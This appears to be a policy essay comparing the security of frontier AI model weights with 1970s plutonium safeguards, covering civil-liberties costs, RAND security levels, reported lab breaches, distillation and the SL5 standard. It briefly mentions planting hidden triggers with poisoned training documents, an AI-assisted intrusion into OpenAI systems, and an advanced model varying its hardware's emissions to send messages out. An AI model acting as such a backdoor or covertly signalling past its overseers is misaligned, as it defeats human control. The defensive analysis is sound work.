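# Whether Securing Frontier AI Would Require Nuclear-Style Security Measures

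## The plutonium precedent and the question for AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them with compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the compute used to train it. Foreign states therefore have a reason to steal weights, and people inside and outside government have proposed protecting the weights with methods that democracies have mostly reserved for military secrets.

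The proposals include guarded data centres, security clearances and workplace monitoring for laboratory staff, limits on which foreign nationals may work with the models, and prosecutions of suspected spies. They also include secrecy rules for research, tracking of advanced chips, identity checks on cloud computing customers, and wider powers to watch people outside the industry. The most far-reaching would put private laboratories under the security rules for defence contractors, or have the state own and run the most advanced projects. Governments and companies already use some of these measures and have only discussed others.

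Democracies had a similar argument about plutonium in the 1970s. The nuclear industry wanted to use it as an ordinary commercial fuel. Critics replied that this would require society to vet workers for loyalty, watch dissenters and suspend ordinary rights in an emergency. Plutonium differs from a computer file in some ways (a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place), but the critics worked out in detail how a security need can lead to a loss of liberty, and that part of their argument doesn't depend on the material being plutonium.

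### How plutonium safeguards worked

Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978), a British judge's report on a proposed nuclear plant, says that plutonium makes up 0.1 to 1 percent of a used fuel rod. Another 2 to 3 percent is intensely radioactive waste, and most of the rest is uranium. While the plutonium is mixed with that waste, a thief would need massive lead containers to handle it. Reprocessing, a chemical treatment, separates the plutonium from the waste. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975) explains that one person or a small group could then carry the plutonium off in light airtight containers. *The Non-State Adversary*, a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reports critics' estimate that 20 pounds, about 9 kilograms, would make a nuclear explosive.

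In the mid-1970s, American plutonium mostly stayed in the waste. Recycling it meant separating it, shipping it to factories, mixing it into new fuel, and then shipping that fuel to reactors and storing it there, and each step created another opportunity for theft.

Plutonium safeguards consisted of accounting for the material, guarding it, and screening the people who handled it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has separate rules for each, which it lists in *Regulations, Guidance, and Communications*.

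Operators account for plutonium by measuring how much enters a plant, how much leaves and how much is still inside. Any shortfall counts as material unaccounted for. Because no measurement is exact, some discrepancy always appears, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American regulator until 1975, tolerated a margin of error of 0.5 percent for plutonium. Ayres pointed out that a careful employee could stay within that margin and take small amounts until there was enough for a bomb. In a plant that handled 1,800 kilograms between two inventories, 0.5 percent is 9 kilograms, enough for one weapon.

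Accounting also does nothing to stop an armed gang that does not care whether the loss is noticed later. Even when accounting detects a theft, it may do so only after the material is gone. In *Locking the Barn Door?*, the journalist Wolf (1981) described a 1979 theft from a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina, in which a temporary worker took 140 pounds of slightly enriched uranium (useless for a bomb) and demanded money. Hours before the extortion note arrived, a computer tracking system showed that the uranium was missing, but the thief already had it.

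Some of these weaknesses came from the limits of the technology at the time. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, installed a much faster accounting system in 1978, and detectors at the exits of weapons plants could detect a thousandth of the material needed for a bomb. But *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that adequate safeguards against theft from commercial reprocessing plants did not yet exist.

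Guarding meant fences, alarms, vaults and armed men, and planners had to decide which threats to prepare for. In 1976 US officials reviewed 15 licensed facilities against two hypothetical threats, one dishonest employee or three well-armed outsiders who might have inside help. They judged eight of the 15 adequate against both. A report to the AEC, which Ayres quotes, recommended preparing for 15 trained attackers, up to three of them insiders. Tom Issacs, a senior safeguards official at the US Department of Energy, told Wolf that assessing the threat was "partly an art".

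Screening was meant to address insiders who were allowed past the fences and whose thefts material accounting might miss. In 1974 Congress authorized the AEC to have the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers investigated. Issacs had modest expectations of background checks, thinking they might discourage bad applicants more than expose them.

### From a stolen metal to lost liberties

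While the AEC was considering whether to allow plutonium recycling, Russell Ayres argued in a Harvard law review that recycling would put separated plutonium into commerce, where someone might steal it. Because one theft could lead to the destruction of a city, any measure that lowered the odds even slightly would seem justified. The government would therefore want loyalty checks on workers, informers and wiretaps among suspect groups and, if plutonium did go missing, mass searches and perhaps martial law. People whose rights suffered would sue, and the courts would defer to the government.

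Most of this depends on the courts, and Ayres gave reasons to expect little from them. American judges already tended to assess a search by weighing the need for it against the intrusion, and hardly any intrusion would outweigh the threat of a nuclear bomb. Wrongly siding with the government would harm some individuals, but wrongly siding with a suspect could help to kill thousands. Officials in an emergency also act on information that the court does not have.

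Ayres concluded that the time to protect liberty was before recycling began, while the danger was still hypothetical. He wanted the AEC to count lost liberties in its environmental impact statement, a legal theory he admitted was novel, and to consider less intrusive safeguards, even if they cost more. He was also unsure that the harsh measures would work, since a country might give up its freedoms and suffer the disaster anyway.

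The physicist Flowers (1976) favoured nuclear power, but in *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”* he concluded for a British Royal Commission that the security measures the industry might need could seriously affect personal liberty, and that this should be a major consideration in any large expansion. The writer Robert Jungk brought the warning to a wide readership in *Der Atomstaat* (1977), where he argued that a nuclear industry would push the state towards authoritarian rule.

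Ayres's prediction has been only partly tested, because large-scale plutonium recycling never went ahead in the United States. President Ford stopped treating reprocessing as inevitable in October 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977. Both acted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons abroad, so their decisions did not settle the civil liberties argument.

Evidence from those years suggests that the early steps in his argument were weaker than they looked. The first projections were that more than a million people would be working with plutonium by 2020. By 1977, according to *The Non-State Adversary*, the estimate was that at most 20,000 workers would need clearances in 2000, and putting the separation plants next to the fuel factories would have ended shipments of pure plutonium. The amount of surveillance that recycling required therefore depended a good deal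 on the industry's size and layout.

Parker reported in 1978 that he had heard no evidence that safeguarding plutonium had so far unduly interfered with civil liberties. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rules of his inquiry barred evidence that would harm the public interest, and he took that to rule out any investigation of how the plant vetted its staff or protected its plutonium.

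Parker also disagreed with the critics about timing. He saw little value in an inquiry into the effects of a large plutonium programme until a first commercial reactor of the new type had run successfully, which was some 15 years away. He reasoned that the losses of liberty people should accept would depend on the alternatives they had by then. The objectors appearing before him answered that by then the country would depend on plutonium for its electricity and could not turn back. Both points are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on how quickly dependence builds up. With AI, it is too late to act at the point Ayres wanted, since companies already train and sell frontier models. Legislatures can still decide on the security measures for those models in advance, one measure at a time.

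### Necessary, useful or merely convenient

People on every side of the plutonium debate argued about what the fuel would "require", but they used the word to make several different claims. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) distinguishes technologies that cannot work without a particular political order from those that merely fit well with one. The political theorist's clearest example of the first kind was the atomic bomb, which he thought must have a rigid chain of command under any government. He added that democracies have to stop that way of running things from spreading to the rest of society. For other technologies, he asked whether the pattern of control follows from the technology itself or is imposed by a governing group for its own purposes.

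For a security measure, this comes to three claims:

- It is necessary if nothing less would keep the weights out of the attacker's hands.
- It is useful if it makes theft harder or less likely, even though something else might do as well.
- It is convenient if it gives the state something it would like to have anyway, such as files on researchers, leverage over a company or less public scrutiny, whatever it does about theft.

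Supporters of a security measure often show that it is useful and then claim that it is necessary, when it may only be useful and convenient. Evidence that background checks on AI researchers catch some spies, for example, shows that the checks are useful. To show that they are necessary, someone would also have to show that tighter technical controls on the model file would fail. If investigators ask about opinions that have no bearing on espionage, convenience starts to look like the better explanation for the checks.

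Winner's history of an 1880s Chicago factory shows how a respectable reason, in this case efficiency, can hide another one. Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines for about $500,000. They made worse castings at higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then they had broken the skilled workers' union, which was McCormick's purpose in installing them.

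How much risk a government will tolerate also matters. One of the three camps that *The Non-State Adversary* describes held that a zero-risk standard would drive managers to the most intrusive techniques, and that Americans should knowingly accept a slightly higher chance of theft to avoid them. The first claim is hard to fault, because if the target is zero, every measure that helps at all becomes necessary.

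### Four questions to put to a measure

In 1975 the lawyers Timothy Dyk, Daniel Marcus and William Kolasky urged the NRC to look, for each security problem, for the solution that restricted liberty least. They would have weighed how deep an intrusion went, how often it happened, how many people it touched and of what kind, how likely officials were to use it, and whether the same intrusion would happen anyway. These factors deal with the cost of a safeguard. They do not establish that the threat exists or that the safeguard works, and for AI both are in dispute. Four broader questions cover these points too:

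- Is the threat real at the level claimed?
- Would the measure stop that attacker?
- Could a control on machines or buildings replace a control on people?
- Can courts, legislators or the public review the measure and end it?

The plutonium record shows how hard it can be to judge the threat. The AEC, and later the Energy Research and Development Administration, recorded 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975, of which 240 were bomb threats. The OTA analysts thought the list incomplete, but they found no evidence that any criminal or terrorist group had ever tried to acquire material for a bomb. They still warned against taking comfort from this, because most new terrorist groups had escaped notice until their first attack. A clean record could mean that security was good or that nobody had tried to steal anything. L.D.Y. Ong, an NRC policy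 analyst, leaned towards the second explanation when Wolf (1981), in *Cornerback Security*, asked him about the weapons plants' boast that they had never lost anything.

A security measure can also fail against the threat used to justify it. Ayres observed that a determined infiltrator would take particular care to look innocent, so vetting may catch careless thieves but miss professionals. Anyone who justifies a check by the threat of a foreign intelligence service has to show that it would work against that service, not just against a disgruntled employee.

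The most promising idea in the plutonium debate was to replace controls on people with technical controls. Engineers could "spike" plutonium with something so radioactive that a thief could not safely open the container, or irradiate new fuel briefly before shipping it. Parker was satisfied that brief irradiation, though costly, would virtually eliminate the terrorist risk. Airport scanners similarly spared millions of travellers a search by hand. The OTA analysts did not expect any technology to remove the need for intrusive measures entirely, particularly once plutonium had gone missing. Technical controls can still spare workers and bystanders much of the loss of liberty, but operators have to pay for them and will not always volunteer to do so.

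Review is the hardest of the four to secure, because the measures often involve secrecy. Parker could not examine the vetting at the plant he was judging, and Britain's standing commission on security could look only at past breaches in the public service. Parker recommended considering an independent body that would check the precautions beforehand and periodically afterwards. Measures can also be hard to end. The OTA analysts doubted that even a carefully limited programme would stay limited if one successful theft angered the public, so legislators who want a measure to lapse have good reason to write the expiry date into the law before anything goes wrong.

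## What a thief would want and how well it is guarded now

Whether the threat to AI is as serious as claimed depends on what a thief would take, who the thief is, and how long the secret has to last. Plutonium planners had one material to guard, but an AI laboratory holds several things that a foreign state might want, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for the others.

### What there is to steal

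The weights are the obvious target, because one file holds the result of all the money, data and know-how that went into training. A study of how to protect that file by RAND (2024), a research organisation with long ties to US national security work, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the file, a thief would need only the compute to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and its architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

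Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights. A description of an architecture is a far smaller file, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. Insights may also be worth more in the long run, since stolen weights give a thief one model while know-how helps with every later one, provided the thief has the compute to train them. A rival can also obtain insights without theft. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, security researcher Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, describes how China recruits some AI researchers with inducements and coerces others.

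A model's outputs are also worth collecting, because a competitor can use them to train a cheaper model, a process called distillation. The laboratory provides these outputs itself, since its business is answering customers' questions.

A saboteur, by contrast, would change how the model behaves instead of taking a copy. Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. He also cited the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs, though that doesn't establish that anyone put the flaw there on purpose. Developers often scrape their training data from public sources, so a saboteur might be able to tamper with it without breaking in.

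Laboratories have also begun to hold secrets that their models discovered. Lohn mentioned a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

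How badly China wants all this is less clear than talk of a race suggests. Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese ones mostly try to reach many users with free models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing blocks American AI services, and by April 2026 China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. Lohn still saw the motive for theft growing, especially for models with an edge in hacking. Keeping a dangerous model off the market makes stealing it more attractive. Anthropic had withheld its bug-finding model Mythos from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

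### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as cracking passwords or attacking outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants or tampering with a supplier's equipment. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Security against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so a laboratory with perfect software is still exposed if someone bribes an engineer.

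The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and worked with the experts to estimate each group's chance of success by each route. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker groups. The security levels are based on these estimates, so a laboratory at SL3 should withstand the third group and any weaker one. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

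| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Joint approval for sensitive access, software that makes copying weights hard, an insider threat programme |
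| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed only about the bottom of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about the measures that do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. For example, some insisted that a laboratory must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. An argument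 for vetting and isolation based on SL4 or SL5 therefore relies on the part of the scale the experts agreed on least.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since looked into how the two laboratories protect themselves, called it "well below what you need" against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

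Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair complaint because such ratings depend on internal details. But in its August risk report, the company described its own security for its more capable models as not good enough. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope", and said that no frontier developer could meet that standard. So Anthropic and its critics disagree about the exact rating but agree that a capable state could probably get in. A laboratory just short of SL3 might also fail to stop a disgruntled employee, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all.

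Outsiders got partway into OpenAI's systems at little cost in September 2026. Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. They got into an internal forum and reached a source code repository, all in under 72 hours, CBS News reported in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026), and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bounty for reporting the flaws.

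The following month, AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, got into Anthropic's business systems through other firms' software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached meeting notes, pay details and staff chats about advanced models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relayed the Washington Post's fuller account, in which Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the later activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused the startup of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral sells security tools, so it has a reason to make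 the breach sound alarming. But Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the newspaper's invitation and thought they showed a real failure to manage outside suppliers.

Both startups were testing defences and reported what they found, but OpenAI has also confirmed a hostile intrusion. Attackers put malicious code into the software library TanStack, stole credentials from two employees' devices and got into a limited part of the company's source code, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Confirms TanStack NPM Supply Chain Attack*. In 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed upcoming technology. Digital Trends reported that the company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data.

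There is no sign that any of these intruders reached model weights. They reached code, forums and chat, where a laboratory's algorithmic insights are likely to be written down. The weights, which attract the most concern, seem to be better protected than those insights.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, goes much further and calls all the American frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. Outsiders have no good way to check this. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a known theft would prove as little for AI as it did for the plutonium plants. The losses of leading models that RAND could point to were leaks, one known and arguably a second. It cited news reports about a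 Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions, records its answers and as much of its reasoning as possible, and trains another model to respond in the same way. The developer does not get the original weights, and the new model only approximates the stronger one, but the developer saves much of the cost of working out how to produce such answers.

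In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA said that China-based AI companies were extracting capabilities from American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A day later Anthropic said it had disrupted attempts by Chinese AI firms to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI had already made similar accusations. All three companies compete with the firms they accuse, and the accusations don't settle how much of China's progress comes from copying, a question Lohn left open.

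Lohn found it unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover distillation, and he doubted that a bill introduced in the Senate in April 2026 would be strong enough. Guards and security clearances don't stop distillation, because the distiller uses the model as a customer. Limiting how much each account can query the model and checking who holds the account could help. RAND included query limits in its SL3 list, though most of its experts were very unsure how well such attacks worked.

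### How weights differ from plutonium

Material accounting can't detect the theft of weights, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. A laboratory has to watch what leaves its machines instead. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes this easier.

A stolen file can also be copied, so recovering it does not end the danger if another copy exists. Mass searches looked reasonable to officials in Ayres's scenario because recovering the stolen plutonium would have ended the danger. This difference strengthens the case for preventing theft and weakens the case for drastic powers afterwards.

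A commercial model has to answer customers at all hours, so its developer keeps it on machines connected to the internet, while plutonium can stay in a vault until a factory needs it. In 2024 RAND thought it infeasible to use off-the-shelf tools to defend such a system against a determined state. Customers can also get closer to having the model by training their own models on the answers they buy. Buying electricity from a reactor doesn't bring a customer closer to having plutonium in this way.

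Someone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, just as a plutonium thief would still have to build a bomb. Running the model for one user takes relatively few chips, but running it for thousands of hackers or a national research programme takes a great many advanced ones, which are in short supply in China. The shortage limits how much a state can do with a stolen model, but it isn't complete protection, because Lohn reported that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of these chips.

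The last difference is how long plutonium and frontier models stay valuable to a thief. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a frontier model keeps its lead only until competitors catch up.

### How many months secrecy buys

Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, and that Chinese companies had taken the lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. If an American company releases a model on 1 January and something comparable is free to download by 1 July, a state that steals the weights on release day gets an equivalent six months early. Stealing them in April gains it three months, and stealing them in July gains it nothing. Perfect secrecy would therefore delay a thief's access to a comparable model by roughly six months, or somewhat more if the best open models trail the best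 Chinese ones.

The calculation leaves out the time before release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a thief who gets in on the first day gains nine months instead of six. The half-year lag also already includes the effect of distillation, so if distillation explains much of how Chinese companies keep up, stopping it as well as theft would lengthen the American lead. The average lag can also be misleading for a particular skill, since a rival may match a model's general ability long before it matches its hacking ability.

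A laboratory must always guard its newest model, but it can stop guarding older ones. Rules that bind people for decades, as nuclear secrecy does, are therefore a poor fit for a model file that is worth hiding for only months. The case for long secrecy has to rest on something that stays valuable for longer, such as algorithmic insights.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, traces how it came to dominate American policy, from a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to the energy secretary's talk of "Manhattan Project 2". She grants that it draws useful attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or a company head. But a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, while she expects most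 of AI's harm to come from people misusing models that companies have deployed. She cites two writers in Foreign Affairs who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful general capability that the public can use and improve. If they are right, keeping spies away from the weights addresses only part of the danger, because the company is already selling access to the model.

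Others doubt that governments can contain the technology at all. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thought they had already lost any chance of monopolising its development. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the knowledge to spread whatever governments do, and would focus on making society better able to withstand misuse. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's security research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Ayres had warned of a domestic version of that thinking in the plutonium debate.

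Supporters of tight security can accept most of this about present models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, conceded in *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that a theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter. He was concerned about later systems, which he expected to decide military competition between states. Unlike present models, they would be able to do AI research themselves, so that each model helps to build a better one.

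In that case, a six-month lag would represent more progress than it does now. Suppose a model doubles the speed of its developer's research, and a rival six months behind gets the same boost only when it reaches the same level. The rival stays six months behind, but the leader makes what used to be a year's progress in that time, so the gap between their systems is twice as wide. With a tenfold speed-up, the gap would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A thief who took the weights at the start would close that gap immediately.

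To keep up after the theft, though, the thief would need enough chips to run the experiments, which a stolen file doesn't provide. So the reply is strongest if the speed-up is large, the thief has plenty of compute, and the leader could use the extra months to do something that others couldn't later undo. If the speed-up is small, the original estimate of about six months is close to right, and harsh measures achieve very little.

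Supporters can also argue that a laboratory that waits until its model can automate research will have started too late, because RAND warned that some of the work needed for SL5 may take years. That is a good reason to begin the engineering now, but a much weaker reason to invoke emergency powers, since a legislature can write them into law beforehand and leave them unused.

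## Locking up model weights

Engineers have begun to write down what that preparation would involve. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies, published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for resisting the most capable states. It supplements the US government's general catalogue of security controls and covers only the parts that a laboratory has to start on years in advance, such as secure buildings and new chip features. A June update under the same title (SL5 Task Force, 2026) lists 43 controls and leaves the network design unchanged.

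The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI and Anthropic are far from that level, since Faisal reported that both are at or just below SL3.

### Cutting the network off

The standard assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything published. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that its state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a defender that is close to automating AI research and would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Because such a laboratory doesn't need to serve the model to customers, it can take the model off the internet.

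Software defences alone would not stop this attacker. RAND's 2024 study explained that monitoring software and modest layers of defence can work against someone with two secret software flaws but fail against someone with 50. RAND had earlier estimated that half of such flaws stay unknown to outsiders for at least five years after an exploit developer finds them. The standard therefore relies on physical limits that work even when the software has failed.

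All work on protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can cover several sites, including a city office, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Inside this network are smaller ones called weight enclaves, each in a single building, and only the enclaves hold the weights. Any program that reads the weights directly, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals, must run in an enclave, and staff must first test and cryptographically sign it. Nobody can write and test code interactively in an enclave. Researchers experiment on the wider isolated network and send requests to the model in the enclave through a controlled connection. Staff carry weights between enclaves on encrypted drives. This exposes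 the weights to theft in transit, as recycling would have exposed plutonium, although a thief would also need the keys to read a drive.

Isolation is a strong defence, but capable states have ways around it. The think tank CSIS warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that even the closed networks of the American nuclear weapons programme are not immune to cyberattack. An AI laboratory also has to keep bringing in new training data, and an attacker can hide instructions or tampered examples in it. The standard requires staff to hold incoming data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and a person reviews whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening now available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

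### A limit on how fast data can leave

The most distinctive control is a hardware-enforced cap on how much data can leave an enclave each second. Weights are very large and a model's answers are mostly small, so a low enough cap lets the answers out but makes stealing the weights too slow to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices the theft.

If the weights take up ten terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy them over a link of one gigabit per second, and about two and a half years over a link of one megabit per second.

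The standard leaves the exact limit to each laboratory. If freely available models catch up in about six months, the copy only has to take longer than that, and a cap of five megabits per second would be low enough for a ten-terabyte file. A laboratory would want a margin, because a thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could round every number in the file to a quarter of its length before sending it, which cuts the two and a half years to under eight months. If the thief had broken into four enclaves holding the same model, each could send a quarter of the smaller file, and the theft would take about two months.

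Whether a low cap is practical for a laboratory depends on how much data its model has to send out. Models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and a token of English takes up roughly four bytes. The table is calculated for a link that runs at full speed all day, with each user receiving about 2,000 words, or 2,700 tokens.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Text that can leave in a day | Users it could serve |
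|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 11 gigabytes | 1 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3 months | 108 gigabytes | 10 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 9 days | 1.1 terabytes | 100 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 10.8 terabytes | 1 billion |

Even the slowest link could serve a million people who only exchange text with a chatbot. But a customer whose AI agents write software continuously might use a million tokens a day, and the same link could serve only about 2,700 such customers. Ten million of them would draw 40 terabytes a day, four times the size of the weights. A cap high enough for that traffic would let a thief take all the weights in six hours. A thief who wanted to stay inconspicuous could use one percent of the traffic and finish in 25 days, so the laboratory would again have to look for the theft in an enormous stream of legitimate output.

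An unreleased model is much easier to protect. If 1,000 researchers each receive a million tokens a day from it, the total is four gigabytes, well under the slowest cap in the table. But the laboratory the standard is meant for would also have its models doing research, and 100,000 agents receiving a million tokens each would need 400 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in 25 days.

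The proposed remedy is to send less output from the enclave. Software inside it can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results, or pass only a plan for an experiment to a weaker model outside, which then carries it out. If nine-tenths of the output stayed inside, the link could be ten times slower and stealing the weights would take about 250 days. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, in its June text, still assumes that the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and calls for other controls where it is not. Laboratories will find it harder to meet that assumption as models do more of the research themselves.

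### Shielded rooms and unfinished chips

The standard would put every machine on the isolated network in a room that follows ICD 705, the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Cables that carry the network's traffic out of the room run through alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted.

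The rooms also need radio shielding, because electronics give off faint signals from which a well-equipped listener can recover data. Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding, specified to let through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues add a less familiar reason for shielding, that an advanced model might vary its hardware's electrical emissions to send messages out.

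The government accredits such rooms for intelligence work. Under the standard, the company's own security chief would accredit them, and the task force lists as an open question whether that would give any real assurance. I expect a company under commercial pressure would inspect its own rooms leniently.

The chips need protections too, because the weights pass through them. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the computer it is plugged into. To do this, the chip has to control who can read its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only code with a valid signature, prove its identity and resist physical tampering.

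Today's chips provide only part of this protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host computer's main processor, not on the AI chip itself. Chip makers' commercial security guarantees also exclude physical attacks. This matters because a protected chip still works on unencrypted weights inside its protected area, according to the security company Irregular. No current product stops an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the chip check the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. Laboratories could also limit enclaves to a few large, pre-checked programs, which needs no help from chip makers but makes the software harder to write.

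Nvidia has since made progress on one of these points. Its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. But encrypted connections don't protect a chip that someone opens up, or stop a harmful sequence of permitted operations. Developers also mix chips from several makers. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that this leaves the weights only as safe as the least secure chip they run on.

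All of these protections depend on secure manufacturing, since someone who alters a chip at the factory can build in a way around every other control. The standard calls for laboratories to keep an inventory of suppliers, buy from several where they can, test a sample of chips before accepting them and inspect critical parts by methods such as X-ray. It does not require them to make everything domestically. Chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, while a project using existing components would risk installing Chinese implants in its data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map the suppliers and discourage purchases from China.

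Finally, the standard requires dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Software can enforce this by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key.

### Running a finished model is easier than building the next one

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that developers can now build SL5 sites that only run finished models, using proven technology. The design includes hardware that lets data travel in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

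This level of security requires a data centre unlike any that a commercial company would choose. In March, Comer and Young (2026) worked through a similar problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, starting from the losses to avoid and cutting every feature they could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few people on site and a service that users can reach only intermittently. They saw little benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. RAND therefore recommends these sites for national security work, emergency response and pilots.

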